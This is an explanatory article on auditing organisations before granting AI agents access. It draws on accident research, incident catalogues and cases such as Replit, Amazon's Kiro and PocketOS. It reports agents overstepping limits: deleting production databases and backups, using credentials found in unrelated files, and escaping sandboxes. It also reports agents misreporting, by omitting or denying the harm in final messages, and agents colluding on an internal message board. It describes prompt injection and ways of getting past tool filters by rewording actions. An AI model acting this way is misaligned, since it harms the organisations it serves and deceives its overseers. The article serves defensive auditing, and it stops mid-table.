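# How AI agents expose dormant faults in organisations, and how to audit before granting them access

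## How a dormant fault becomes an incident

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reacts to the results. Agents write and run code, change cloud servers, answer mail and make payments, often in organisations whose computer systems developed around human staff. Those systems contain mistakes that have never caused harm, such as a password that nobody cancelled or a test system that is still connected to the live one. An agent may trigger any of them. Auditing before granting access is meant to find them first, and is based on the idea from accident research that many of the causes of an accident are in place long before it happens.

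Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. Years ago, somebody pointed the test settings at the live customer database for convenience, and by luck no test has written to it since. The setting is a latent fault, a weakness in code, configuration or procedure that causes no harm until some action triggers it. It is also part of the company's security debt, the known and unknown weaknesses that have built up because people put off fixing them. Much security debt is more mundane. In *AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems, They're Revealing Them*, a column for a consultancy, Larry English describes organisations that copy permissions from one employee to the next and let people keep their old access when they change roles.

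The agent's mandate is what the company asked and allowed it to do, which here is to repair a test. Its effective authority is everything it can cause, given its tools, the credentials it can reach, its network access and the controls that the systems enforce. If the developer's database login is stored on the same machine, that authority includes deleting the customer table. The blast radius is the set of systems and data that one wrong action can damage. Here that is the customer table, and the backups too if the same login can delete them.

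A gap between mandate and effective authority is a latent fault that can lie dormant for a long time while everything appears to work. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team of three developers who ran coding agents with approval prompts switched off, on machines whose credentials could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. These were scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing and recorded no incident. But no control would have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before a command ran. The authors work for a security vendor and keep the underlying records confidential. They offer the case as an illustration and do not estimate how common such set-ups are.

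### Latent conditions and active failures

The psychologist James Reason distinguished active from latent human failures in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), drawing on disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, usually by someone at the front line, such as a pilot, train driver or control room operator. A latent failure is an earlier decision or action whose damage lies dormant until it combines with a local trigger. At Zeebrugge, the active failure was leaving harbour with the bow doors open. The crew were also overworked and short of hands, and management was pressing them to keep to a tight schedule.

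*Human error* (Reason, 2000) renamed the dormant faults "latent conditions" and set out Reason's best-known model, in which each layer of defence is a slice of Swiss cheese and an accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. The article also compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even if people swat them one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

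Reason's 1990 paper supports the argument with an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysis identified 387 root causes, and operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the others began in maintenance work or in decisions by managers. The figures are old, they come from one industry, and they depend on where an analyst stops looking for causes. The paper's practical conclusion has lasted better than the figures. Nobody can foresee all the local triggers, but people who know a system and have access to it can assess its latent failures in advance. Reason also wrote that this idea would fail if investigators could recognise latent failures only in hindsight, after a particular accident. An audit done before granting an AI agent access could fail for the same reason.

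*How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook, gives a reason to expect such an audit to find many faults. Complex systems always contain several flaws at once, because removing them all costs too much and because it is hard to see beforehand how a small flaw could contribute to an accident. The systems keep running because they have redundancy and people who make them work. Cook counts staff as a layer of defence, because they steer work away from the fragile parts and prepare ways to retreat. In an office, for example, an administrator might know never to run the clean-up script at the end of the month. An agent won't have that knowledge if nobody has written it down.

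### What changes when the actor is an agent

Agents take more actions per hour than people do. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions between developers and agents, cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 a session. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. In *SWE-chat* (2026), another collection of real sessions, more than 45% of the calls were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system and can do nearly anything the logged-in user can. In 48% of the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent also handed at least one task to a subagent, so a developer who starts one agent may have several at work.

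Agents can also do more damage before anyone stops them. *TraceLab* (2026), which measured the workloads of coding agents, found that 70% of tool calls in Claude sessions finished in under a second. A person watching the screen cannot interrupt an action that short. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them.

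Agents also take different routes from staff. Staff avoid some actions out of habit, caution or embarrassment, and a system can depend on that restraint without anybody noticing. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant whose user wanted gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. Most members would never have found out whether the booking system allowed this. In a small experiment reported in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 a task that needed only its tools for reading and writing files. The agent used the shell instead in four out of ten runs.

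Finally, an agent tends to treat every credential that works as permission to use it, whereas an employee who finds a colleague's password on a note knows they don't have permission. In another of Goel's scenarios, where the agent ran untrusted commands, it reached secrets stored in its environment in all ten runs. Ten runs on one older model are weak evidence about rates, and reaching a secret is not the same as using it. Agents do use them, however. A sponsored post on the site of ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, describes an agent that found an access token, assumed what it covered, and wiped a production database and its backups in seconds. The account fits the deletion at the software company PocketOS.

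A scheduled script can run thousands of commands in an hour, but it follows steps that somebody wrote in advance. An agent improvises as employees do, but at closer to the speed of a script, so neither the checks that organisations built for scripts nor those they built for staff quite fit it.

### The arithmetic of the wait

Let p be the chance that one action triggers a given latent fault. The action misses the fault with chance 1 − p. If every action is an independent draw, n actions in a row all miss it with chance (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one trigger is

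1 − (1 − p)^n

and the average wait for the first trigger is 1/p actions.

The table compares three workloads for a hypothetical fault with p = 1 in 10,000. It includes only privileged actions, which are those that can change or delete something important.

| Privileged actions a day | Average wait | Chance of a trigger within 1 day | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 days | 0.2% | 5.8% |
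| 200 | 50 days | 2% | 45% |
| 2,000 | 5 days | 18% | 99.8% |

The fault is the same in every row. At 20 actions a day, roughly what a careful administrator might do, it will probably stay dormant for most of a year. At 2,000 a day, it is almost certain to be triggered within a month. At 59 tool calls a session, 2,000 calls take about 34 sessions, which a mid-sized development team could run in a day. Many of those calls only read files, so reaching 2,000 privileged actions a day would take a larger deployment.

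A clean record from the years before agents is weak evidence that an organisation will be safe with one, even in the first week. Suppose that staff have taken 10,000 privileged actions over 500 days without incident. Even if each action had a 3 in 10,000 chance of triggering a dormant fault, there would be about a one in twenty chance of a record this clean. At the same rate, an agent taking 2,000 actions a day would trigger a fault every 1.7 days on average.

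Real organisations have many faults, and Reason assumed that the likelihood of an accident rises with their number. With 50 independent faults like the one above, each action has about a 1 in 200 chance of triggering at least one. That means a trigger every ten days at the slow rate and about ten a day at the fast one. If a workload grows a hundredfold, the organisation must remove 99 of every 100 equally likely faults to restore the old wait between triggers. An audit that found and fixed half of them would be good by most standards, but it would only double the wait, for example from five days to ten. There is therefore a case for also cutting the number of privileged actions and limiting the damage each can do.

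For that damage there is a second formula:

loss = damage per action × actions per minute × minutes until stopped

Suppose each wrong action corrupts ten customer records. An employee who takes one wrong action a minute for ten minutes before a colleague stops them corrupts 100 records. An agent that takes 30 a minute corrupts 3,000 in the same time. Somebody would have to stop the agent within 20 seconds to limit the damage to 100 records. Automated trading carried the same risk long before language models. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, the loss grew for as long as old code kept sending orders.

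When a single wrong command deletes a database, the last two terms hardly matter. The total damage depends almost entirely on the damage per action, whose upper limit is the blast radius. Faster monitoring would therefore not reduce the damage here, as it would with the corrupted records.

Both formulas simplify by treating actions as independent draws, so the true chance of triggering a fault can be higher or lower than they give. An agent that repeats one harmless command 2,000 times hardly raises that chance. An agent that meets an obstacle and tries one workaround after another raises it much more, because unusual actions are the most likely to trigger a fault.

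*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) applies the same formula to several agents. If N agents each have chance F of causing an effect outside their approved scope, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − F)^N. For 50 agents at 1% each, that is 39%. But agents that share a model, an environment or a hard task may fail together, and then the true figure can be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

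The table also holds p fixed while n grows, but an agent may well raise both. Bouke splits the chance of an out-of-scope effect at each attempt into two factors, the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope and the chance that the environment lets it through. If an agent tries something out of scope in 4% of attempts and half of those get through, the chance of an effect is 2%, and halving either factor reduces it to 1%. Training and instructions mainly affect what the agent tries, and the developer mostly controls them. Isolation, permissions and credential handling mainly affect what gets through, and they are mostly controlled by whoever runs the environment. Bouke cautions that the split does not cleanly divide blame, because what an agent tries depends partly on what it finds it can access.

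### Old faults or new ones

How much an audit can achieve depends on whether agents mostly reveal faults that organisations already had, which is disputed. English writes that the biggest risk "isn't what AI creates, but what it reveals". Goel concludes that many of the risks come from tools with too much privilege and from authority that agents inherit from their surroundings, rather than from novel vulnerabilities. Neither source is strong evidence. English's column is an opinion piece from a consultancy. Goel's analysis assumes that the infrastructure works as designed and that the risk stems from excess privilege, so its conclusion partly follows from its assumptions.

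On the rival view, agents bring faults of their own. Cook warned that new technology often removes familiar small failures but makes possible rare, large ones that are hard to foresee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that autonomy can "amplify conventional cyber risks", which fits the claim that agents expose old faults, but they also list dangers that would remain even if permissions were in order. For example, an outsider can plant instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection), and an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

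In a request for information (Federal Register, 2026), the US government similarly separated risks that agents share with other software from novel risks that arise from the models inside them, and asked about the novel ones. According to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), respondents widely agreed that agents present novel threats, which is unsurprising given the question. They also widely agreed that basic security practice is still relevant but needs adapting.

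Incident records alone do not establish that old faults explain incidents. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined, the environment allowed an effect outside the agent's scope. That count is limited evidence, because incidents tend to be recorded when something gets through, and reports rarely count the attempts that a boundary blocked. In 13 of the 22, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help, which concerns the agent's behaviour rather than an old fault.

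Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran five current models on them repeatedly, both with the suspected hazard present and in a matched control where only that hazard was removed. The agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% without it. In these reconstructions, then, the harm almost always depended on the hazard. It also depended on what the agent did, since at least two thirds of the runs with the hazard ended without the harm. Some of the hazards were ordinary faults, such as a database that tests shared with a live site. Others were text planted by an attacker, which an organisation cannot remove in advance.

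This fits the pattern Reason described, in which several causes are each necessary but none is sufficient. An old fault and bad behaviour by the agent can therefore both contribute to one incident. Two comparisons help distinguish their roles. If removing the fault would have prevented the harm whatever the model did, an audit could have prevented it too. If an employee with the same access and task would have caused the same harm, the agent only made it happen sooner.

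## What recorded agent incidents say to check first

ROGUE-AI is Wang and colleagues' framework for rebuilding incidents. They first collected and checked incident reports to choose which incidents to rebuild, and the resulting catalogue helps show where an audit should begin.

### The catalogue

The researchers used language-model agents for most of the work. In six rounds of web searches, these agents found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents then compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's own account or a security advisory. They confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources.

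In one of the conflicts, a headline said that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A catalogue built from headlines would have attributed the loss to an agent.

Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 met the conditions for rebuilding, mainly that an action the agent chose had caused the harm. The 199 include 89 attacks that security researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 28 events in vendors' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns. The other 72 caused harm in real use. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of the 72 cases of real harm. In 62 of the 72, nobody attacked the agent, which missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. The most common result was lost data, in 32 cases.

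| Root cause | What the agent did | Cases of real harm (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file path, recipient or amount | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step that would normally need a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left its scope, or tampered with tests or controls, to reach its goal | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 7 |
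| Untrusted instruction | Followed text from an outside source, as in prompt injection | 2 |

Two language models from different vendors chose a root cause for each incident, and a third settled disagreements. When the third model labelled the 72 cases again without seeing the earlier labels, it chose the same cause in 55. That agreement is too low to conclude that wrong targets are more common than unchecked authority, but together these two causes make up 44 of the 72 cases, well ahead of any other cause.

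The labels also describe the agent's decision rather than the state of the organisation. "Wrong target" covers the DataTalks.Club incident, in which a coding agent destroyed a site's live servers, but the label does not record why the agent had access to those servers. The labelling guide reserved "unchecked authority" for cases that no other label fitted, so excess authority probably contributed to more than 21 incidents.

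Public reports are a biased sample because people write about dramatic losses. The three developers whose agents deleted scratch tables, for example, recorded no incident. Eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, which could reflect wider use of agents, more reporting or both. Nobody counted the sessions that ended well, so auditors can use the catalogue to choose which causes to look for first, but not to estimate how likely any of them is.

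### Rebuilding an incident with and without its hazard

The study's main example is the Replit incident of July 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the system. According to the incident report, the loss happened because development work and the live site shared a database.

In the rebuilt version, an agent works in an isolated container with a real shell. Its instructions include a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken in a demo application. According to a readme file, the previews, tests and live site all use one database. The test set-up recreates the table of executives in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 production records. The matched control has the same freeze, bug and command, but its tests create their tables in a temporary database,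 so running them does no damage.

For a model M, a hazard H and a harm h, the effect of the hazard is

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where ¬H means that the hazard is absent. The "do" means that the experimenters set the hazard themselves instead of observing where it happens to occur. In real companies, shared databases may go together with hurried staff or poor backups, and a simple comparison between companies would mix up these causes. Suppose that a model wiped the records in 6 of 15 sessions with the shared database and in none of 15 with the temporary one. The estimated effect would be 0.4 − 0, or 40 percentage points.

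A program decides whether harm occurred by inspecting the final state of the files, the database or the sent mail, without relying on the agent's report. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, so a company that investigates an incident by asking the agent what happened may get a false answer.

According to the paper's introduction, current models wiped the records in about half of the Replit sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 66 sessions, GPT-5.6-sol deleted nothing in three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three. If the overall figure is right, most of the deletions came from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

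The harm rates given earlier for the five models, 18% to 33% with the hazard and at most 1% without it, come from 108 reconstructions of 96 incidents. Before testing any model, the researchers ran a deliberately reckless script in both versions of each reconstruction, and it had to cause the harm with the hazard and fail to cause it without. A version that passes the second check leaves very few ways to do that particular damage, so the low rate confirms that the researchers removed the right thing. It doesn't mean that a company which fixes one hazard will be 99% safe, because real systems contain others.

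Every reconstruction copies a situation that had already gone wrong once, and the researchers chose them to cover many kinds of incident rather than to match how often each kind occurs. The 18% to 33% range is therefore not the failure rate of agents in ordinary work.

In the study's main runs, at least one of the five current models repeated the harm in 57 of the 108 reconstructions, or just over half. The headline figure of 89% also counts 23 reconstructions in which older or weaker models caused the harm, and 16 that reproduced it after repairs, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing detail of the product. The remaining 12 never reproduced it.

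### How far the environment explains the harm

Differences between the reconstructed situations explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, compared with 18% for the root-cause label and 2% for differences between the five models. Two hazards that share the label "wrong target" can have very different results, so an auditor learns more by testing the company's own systems than by sorting its hazards into categories.

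Part of the 75% comes from the experiment itself, so the environment probably accounts for less of the harm than these figures suggest. The researchers also gave each reconstruction to a cheap model told to follow every instruction it met. In 44 of the 51 reconstructions where the five models had caused no harm, this model caused none either. Some of those reconstructions lacked a detail that the original incident depended on, so the variance between situations partly measures how well each reconstruction worked.

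The 2% depends on which models the researchers compared, and these five were of similar strength. Anthropic made a more revealing comparison by testing successive models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain an agent. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The rate fell more than twelvefold even though the sandbox was weakened for both models.

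The share of the variance explained by the model depends on which models are tested. The overall harm rates of the five models in ROGUE-AI have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 18 points for two models at 39% and 3.1%. By a rough calculation, if the five had differed that much and everything else had stayed the same, the model would have explained about 15% of the variance instead of 2%. The situation would still have mattered more, but it would have been hard to call the model unimportant.

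The improvement also applies to the generally available Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Even at a rate of 3.1%, if opportunities were independent and resembled the test scenarios, 50 of them would give about a 79% chance of at least one use of outside credentials or files.

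ROGUE-AI itself contains evidence that models matter. Wang and colleagues ran two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, through ten reconstructions of destructive incidents with approval prompts switched off. In nine of the ten, neither agent caused harm. In the Replit case, both stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze. Each agent had only three sessions per incident, which is weak evidence about any single hazard, but 27 sessions per agent without harm across the nine incidents is a good record.

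Both products failed the tenth case every time. It involved files that a Mac had moved to Apple's iCloud storage, leaving empty placeholders on the disk. The agents copied the placeholders, deleted the originals and lost the files. A careful model did not help, because the placeholders passed the check that the user had asked for.

The same two models did about as well in the researchers' own simple agent program as in the commercial products, so the care probably came from the models rather than the software around them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in four of the ten cases in that same program. Across 63 reconstructions, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five older models. Anybody can run the reconstructions, and testing one of the five models on all of them cost between $0.54 and $47 at list prices, so a company choosing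 between models can afford to compare them this way.

To find out why agents caused harm, the researchers cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose again with one thing changed. In 63 sessions, harm fell by at least half when they removed the task's request for the step or the pressure to take it. In 53, a warning given early or late had that effect, which suggests the agent had never noticed the hazard. But in 42 sessions, the agent kept taking the harmful step whatever they changed, even when a warning came directly before it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of these 42, and GPT-5.6-luna for none.

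The organisation's systems and the tasks it writes therefore both affect the harm, while the choice of model affects how often an agent fails to avoid a hazard. Auditors cannot assume that a better model will avoid every hazard, as the iCloud case shows, or that a clean result with one model will hold for another.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's sources said that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They also said that AI tools had the same permissions as the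 engineers who ran them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

In a published reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. The company also told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

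Both accounts can be true, because they explain different parts of the event. Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the misconfigured role let the deletion go through. A narrower role would have blocked it, and the same broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had repaired the environment instead.

Amazon's account is convincing on whether an audit could have prevented the interruption. A review of the engineer's role before Kiro used it might have found the excess permissions, and removing them would have prevented the deletion whatever Kiro tried to do. Calling the agent's involvement a coincidence is harder to support. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that an engineer given the same task would have done so. Neither side has published the task or the steps that led to the deletion, so we can't tell.

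"User error" is also an odd name for the fault, because an overly broad access role and a missing second approval are weaknesses in how an organisation grants authority. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which changes the organisation's process rather than one engineer's behaviour. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80% of developers to use Kiro each week. Reason would have examined this target as a possible latent condition, though no public evidence connects it to this interruption.

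Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to clear it of blame, and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The two also disagree about whether a second AI-related event affected AWS.

Wang and colleagues' experiments did not settle the matter. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 30 runs of their reconstruction, and neither commercial coding agent did in three. A version with simulated cloud tools also caused no harm, even after repairs and with older models. Kiro could still have been at fault, because the reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it, and the researchers had to guess the rest.

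A later dispute at Amazon involved a different kind of fault. The company's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Amazon's explanation that only one of them involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting had first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting.

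By Amazon's own account, an old wiki document, an agent and an engineer all contributed to that incident. The engineer made the change, so narrower permissions for the agent would not have prevented it, and an audit that looked only at permissions would have missed the wiki.

### What warnings and other defences achieved

If agents often cause harm because they miss a hazard, telling them about it should help. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 7 to 11 reconstructions where each model had failed most often, so harm rates without a warning were high, at 85% to 98%. They added a note after every tool output. A note that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would drop the production database, reduced harm for all five models. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the rates for the other four fell to 62% or less.

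The content of the note mattered. Harm stayed at 83% to 98% with a note of the same length that left out the hazard, and at 58% to 82% with a note that gave the fact without the consequence. It stayed at 67% to 80% when the user's message repeated the rule, as many managers might do after an incident. Providing a safe way to do the task did little unless the task also mentioned that option, which reduced harm to between 17% and 60%.

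A warning of this kind is useful when a hazard has to stay for a while, such as a shared database that will take months to separate. But somebody has to find the hazard before writing the warning, so warnings depend on an audit. Agents rarely find the hazard themselves. In 64 of the 164 harmful sessions whose transcripts the researchers examined, an earlier tool output had shown the hazard, but the agent never named it before acting.

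The researchers also tested defences taken from the incident reports and vendors' fixes. The table adds up the sessions of all five models. For the last column, they changed the form of the harmful action to get past the defence, for example by moving forbidden data to an address that a filter did not list.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions after the change of form |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
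| Checks in the tools, such as lists of allowed actions, narrower credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Checks in the tools worked well until somebody changed the form of the action. Many of them match the text of a command or an address, which can usually be written in more than one way. The study groups these text filters with narrower credentials, so it does not show how well credentials would have worked alone. One direct comparison used a tool whose description changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it depended on a digital fingerprint of the description, checked at every call.

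Confirmation has a perfect record in the table, but it was tested with a simulated user who never tired and approved only what the task had asked for. Real users approve things they haven't read. Confirmation can also keep agents from finishing their work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation (26%), compared with 94 of 234 without any defence (40%). With data tracking, it finished 18 of 27. The drop with confirmation may be specific to that model, since the other four finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without. The percentages with and without confirmation come from different mixes of tasks, so we can't tell from them how confirmation itself affects task completion.

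### An order for the checks

The incident record supports first checking what the agent can reach and change. Wrong targets and unchecked authority account for 61% of the cases of real harm, and an agent can cause either kind only if its access allows the action. That access includes old logins. In July 2025, the Replit agent held production credentials. In a reconstruction of a 2026 incident at an Australian health portal, the five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. They entered it in none of the 30 control sessions.

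For every action on that list that would be hard to undo, the auditor should then ask what would stop the agent from taking it by mistake. An instruction in the prompt is weak protection, and it is safer to require a second person's approval or give the agent credentials that don't allow deletion. Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the Cost Explorer interruption.

The next check is whether systems and files are what they appear to be. Agents in the catalogue damaged live databases that looked like test ones and lost files that were only placeholders. The auditor can trace the steps an agent would take through an ordinary task and check what each name, path and setting really points to. The auditor can also look for out-of-date documents at this stage, since an agent may act on them or pass their advice to a person.

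The auditor should also check whether the agent can finish its task within its mandate, because an agent that can neither finish nor stop has more reason to look for unusual ways to complete the task. Bouke found that in 6 of 22 incidents the agent could not finish within its mandate, and the reports on another 9 do not include this information. In one incident the agent tried to stop, but the software running it did not act on the attempt.

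At OpenAI in July 2026, agents with an impossible task in a cyber security evaluation opened a message board on an internal service, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues recreated the first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key that their task needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for it there, but none of the 70 posted when the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other workers, although their prompt also mentioned scoring, which may have added pressure. These results give auditors a reason to remove shared services that the task does not need.

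Outside text and installed components come later in this order because they caused few of the recorded harms. Their ranking is less certain, though, because attackers may not yet be using the methods researchers have demonstrated. Malicious or altered components caused harm in 49% to 73% of the sessions that contained them, the highest rates of any root cause, while untrusted instructions did so in 0% to 28%. A company whose agents install tools from public sources should check installed components earlier.

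The recorded incidents can't be used to rank old code among the things to check, because none of the catalogue's root causes covers it. A labeller who found an agent running a forgotten script would have filed the case under another cause. The evidence for checking old code comes from older automation, including the loss at Knight Capital.

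## Listing what the agent could do with every credential in reach

Checking what an agent can reach and change starts with its credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that computer systems accept as proof of the right to act. Many are API tokens, strings of characters that a program sends with its commands to another system's application programming interface (API). Anyone who holds the string can use it. Ganesan (2026) observes in *Agent Authenticator* that coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as a key for a code repository or a login for a cloud service. An auditor who lists these credentials and what each one permits can compare what the agent is able to do with what it is supposed to do.

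### The procedure

1. List every identity the agent runs under. It may be the developer's own account, a service account on a server or the account of whoever built the agent. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent can run on its maker's credentials, and everyone who uses it then acts with the maker's permissions.
2. Search everything those identities can read. Credentials turn up in configuration files, shell start-up files, command histories, saved browser sessions, the settings of connected tools and environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to each program. The search should cover the whole machine, since an agent with a shell can usually read far more than its project folder.
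3. Look up what each credential permits, whatever its creator intended it for.
4. Trace what those rights reach, including live databases and their backups.
5. Compare the result with the mandate and mark everything the task does not need.
6. Remove the credentials that the agent can do without, narrow the rights of the others, and shorten the life of whatever remains.

Software can do most of the searching for credentials. Looking up what each one permits takes more care, but a harmless request is often enough. Railway, which hosts other firms' applications and databases, documents one such query in its *Public API*. The query returns the user's name and email address, and fails with any token limited to one workspace or project. An auditor who finds an unlabelled Railway token can therefore quickly learn whether it covers a whole account. A script that checks only the status code would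 get this wrong, because the API returns code 200 even when it denies a query and puts the denial in the body of the reply.

The audit should check whether the same credential can delete backups, and whether some other action deletes them as a side effect. For example, according to Railway's *Point in time recovery*, switching that recovery feature off on an ordinary database also deletes its archive, unless somebody edits the change before applying it.

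### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its data on Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging, a test copy of the live system. The founder, Crane, described what happened in a long post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

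The agent encountered a credential mismatch in staging and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk), though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for the whole Railway account. The agent sent a single deletion call, which Railway's API carried out immediately because it required no confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the backups disappeared from view with it, all within nine seconds by Crane's account.

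The latest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

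Much of the attention went to the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent produced this afterwards because Crane asked for an explanation, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The command is better evidence, and Crane and Railway both published the same one.

### Where Railway's account differs

Railway replied in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that the API ran the deletion immediately. The two accounts conflict on tokens and backups.

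Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token works in only one environment, such as staging. Crane was therefore partly wrong to write that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every one was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Crane's token was of the broadest kind. The narrower tokens, as Railway describes them, limit where a token works but not which actions it allows there, so one for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete production data. In the support thread *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun had asked whether a read-only token existed, and another customer later wanted one for use with AI agents.

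Crane wrote that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, so one deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab explained in a post that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. The data came back, so Crane was wrong that nothing recent had survived. But PocketOS could not restore the off-site copies itself and went without them for a weekend. An auditor should count only the backups that the organisation can restore itself, or that a supplier has promised to restore within a stated time.

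Both dangers were public knowledge before the incident. Railway's documentation included the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane's post quotes. In tlonny's thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, a customer who often wiped test volumes had asked for protection against accidentally wiping production. Another customer suggested keeping a backup elsewhere.

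On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident, a customer with two conflicting volumes had deleted the wrong one through the same API call and lost a production database. In the resulting thread, *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the call deletes at once and permanently, as the API documentation stated. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's staff therefore knew about this difference, but anyone who had tested deletion only in the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that API deletions were recoverable too.

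The table shows what an inventory of the token could have recorded on 23 April.

| Question | Answer | How an auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
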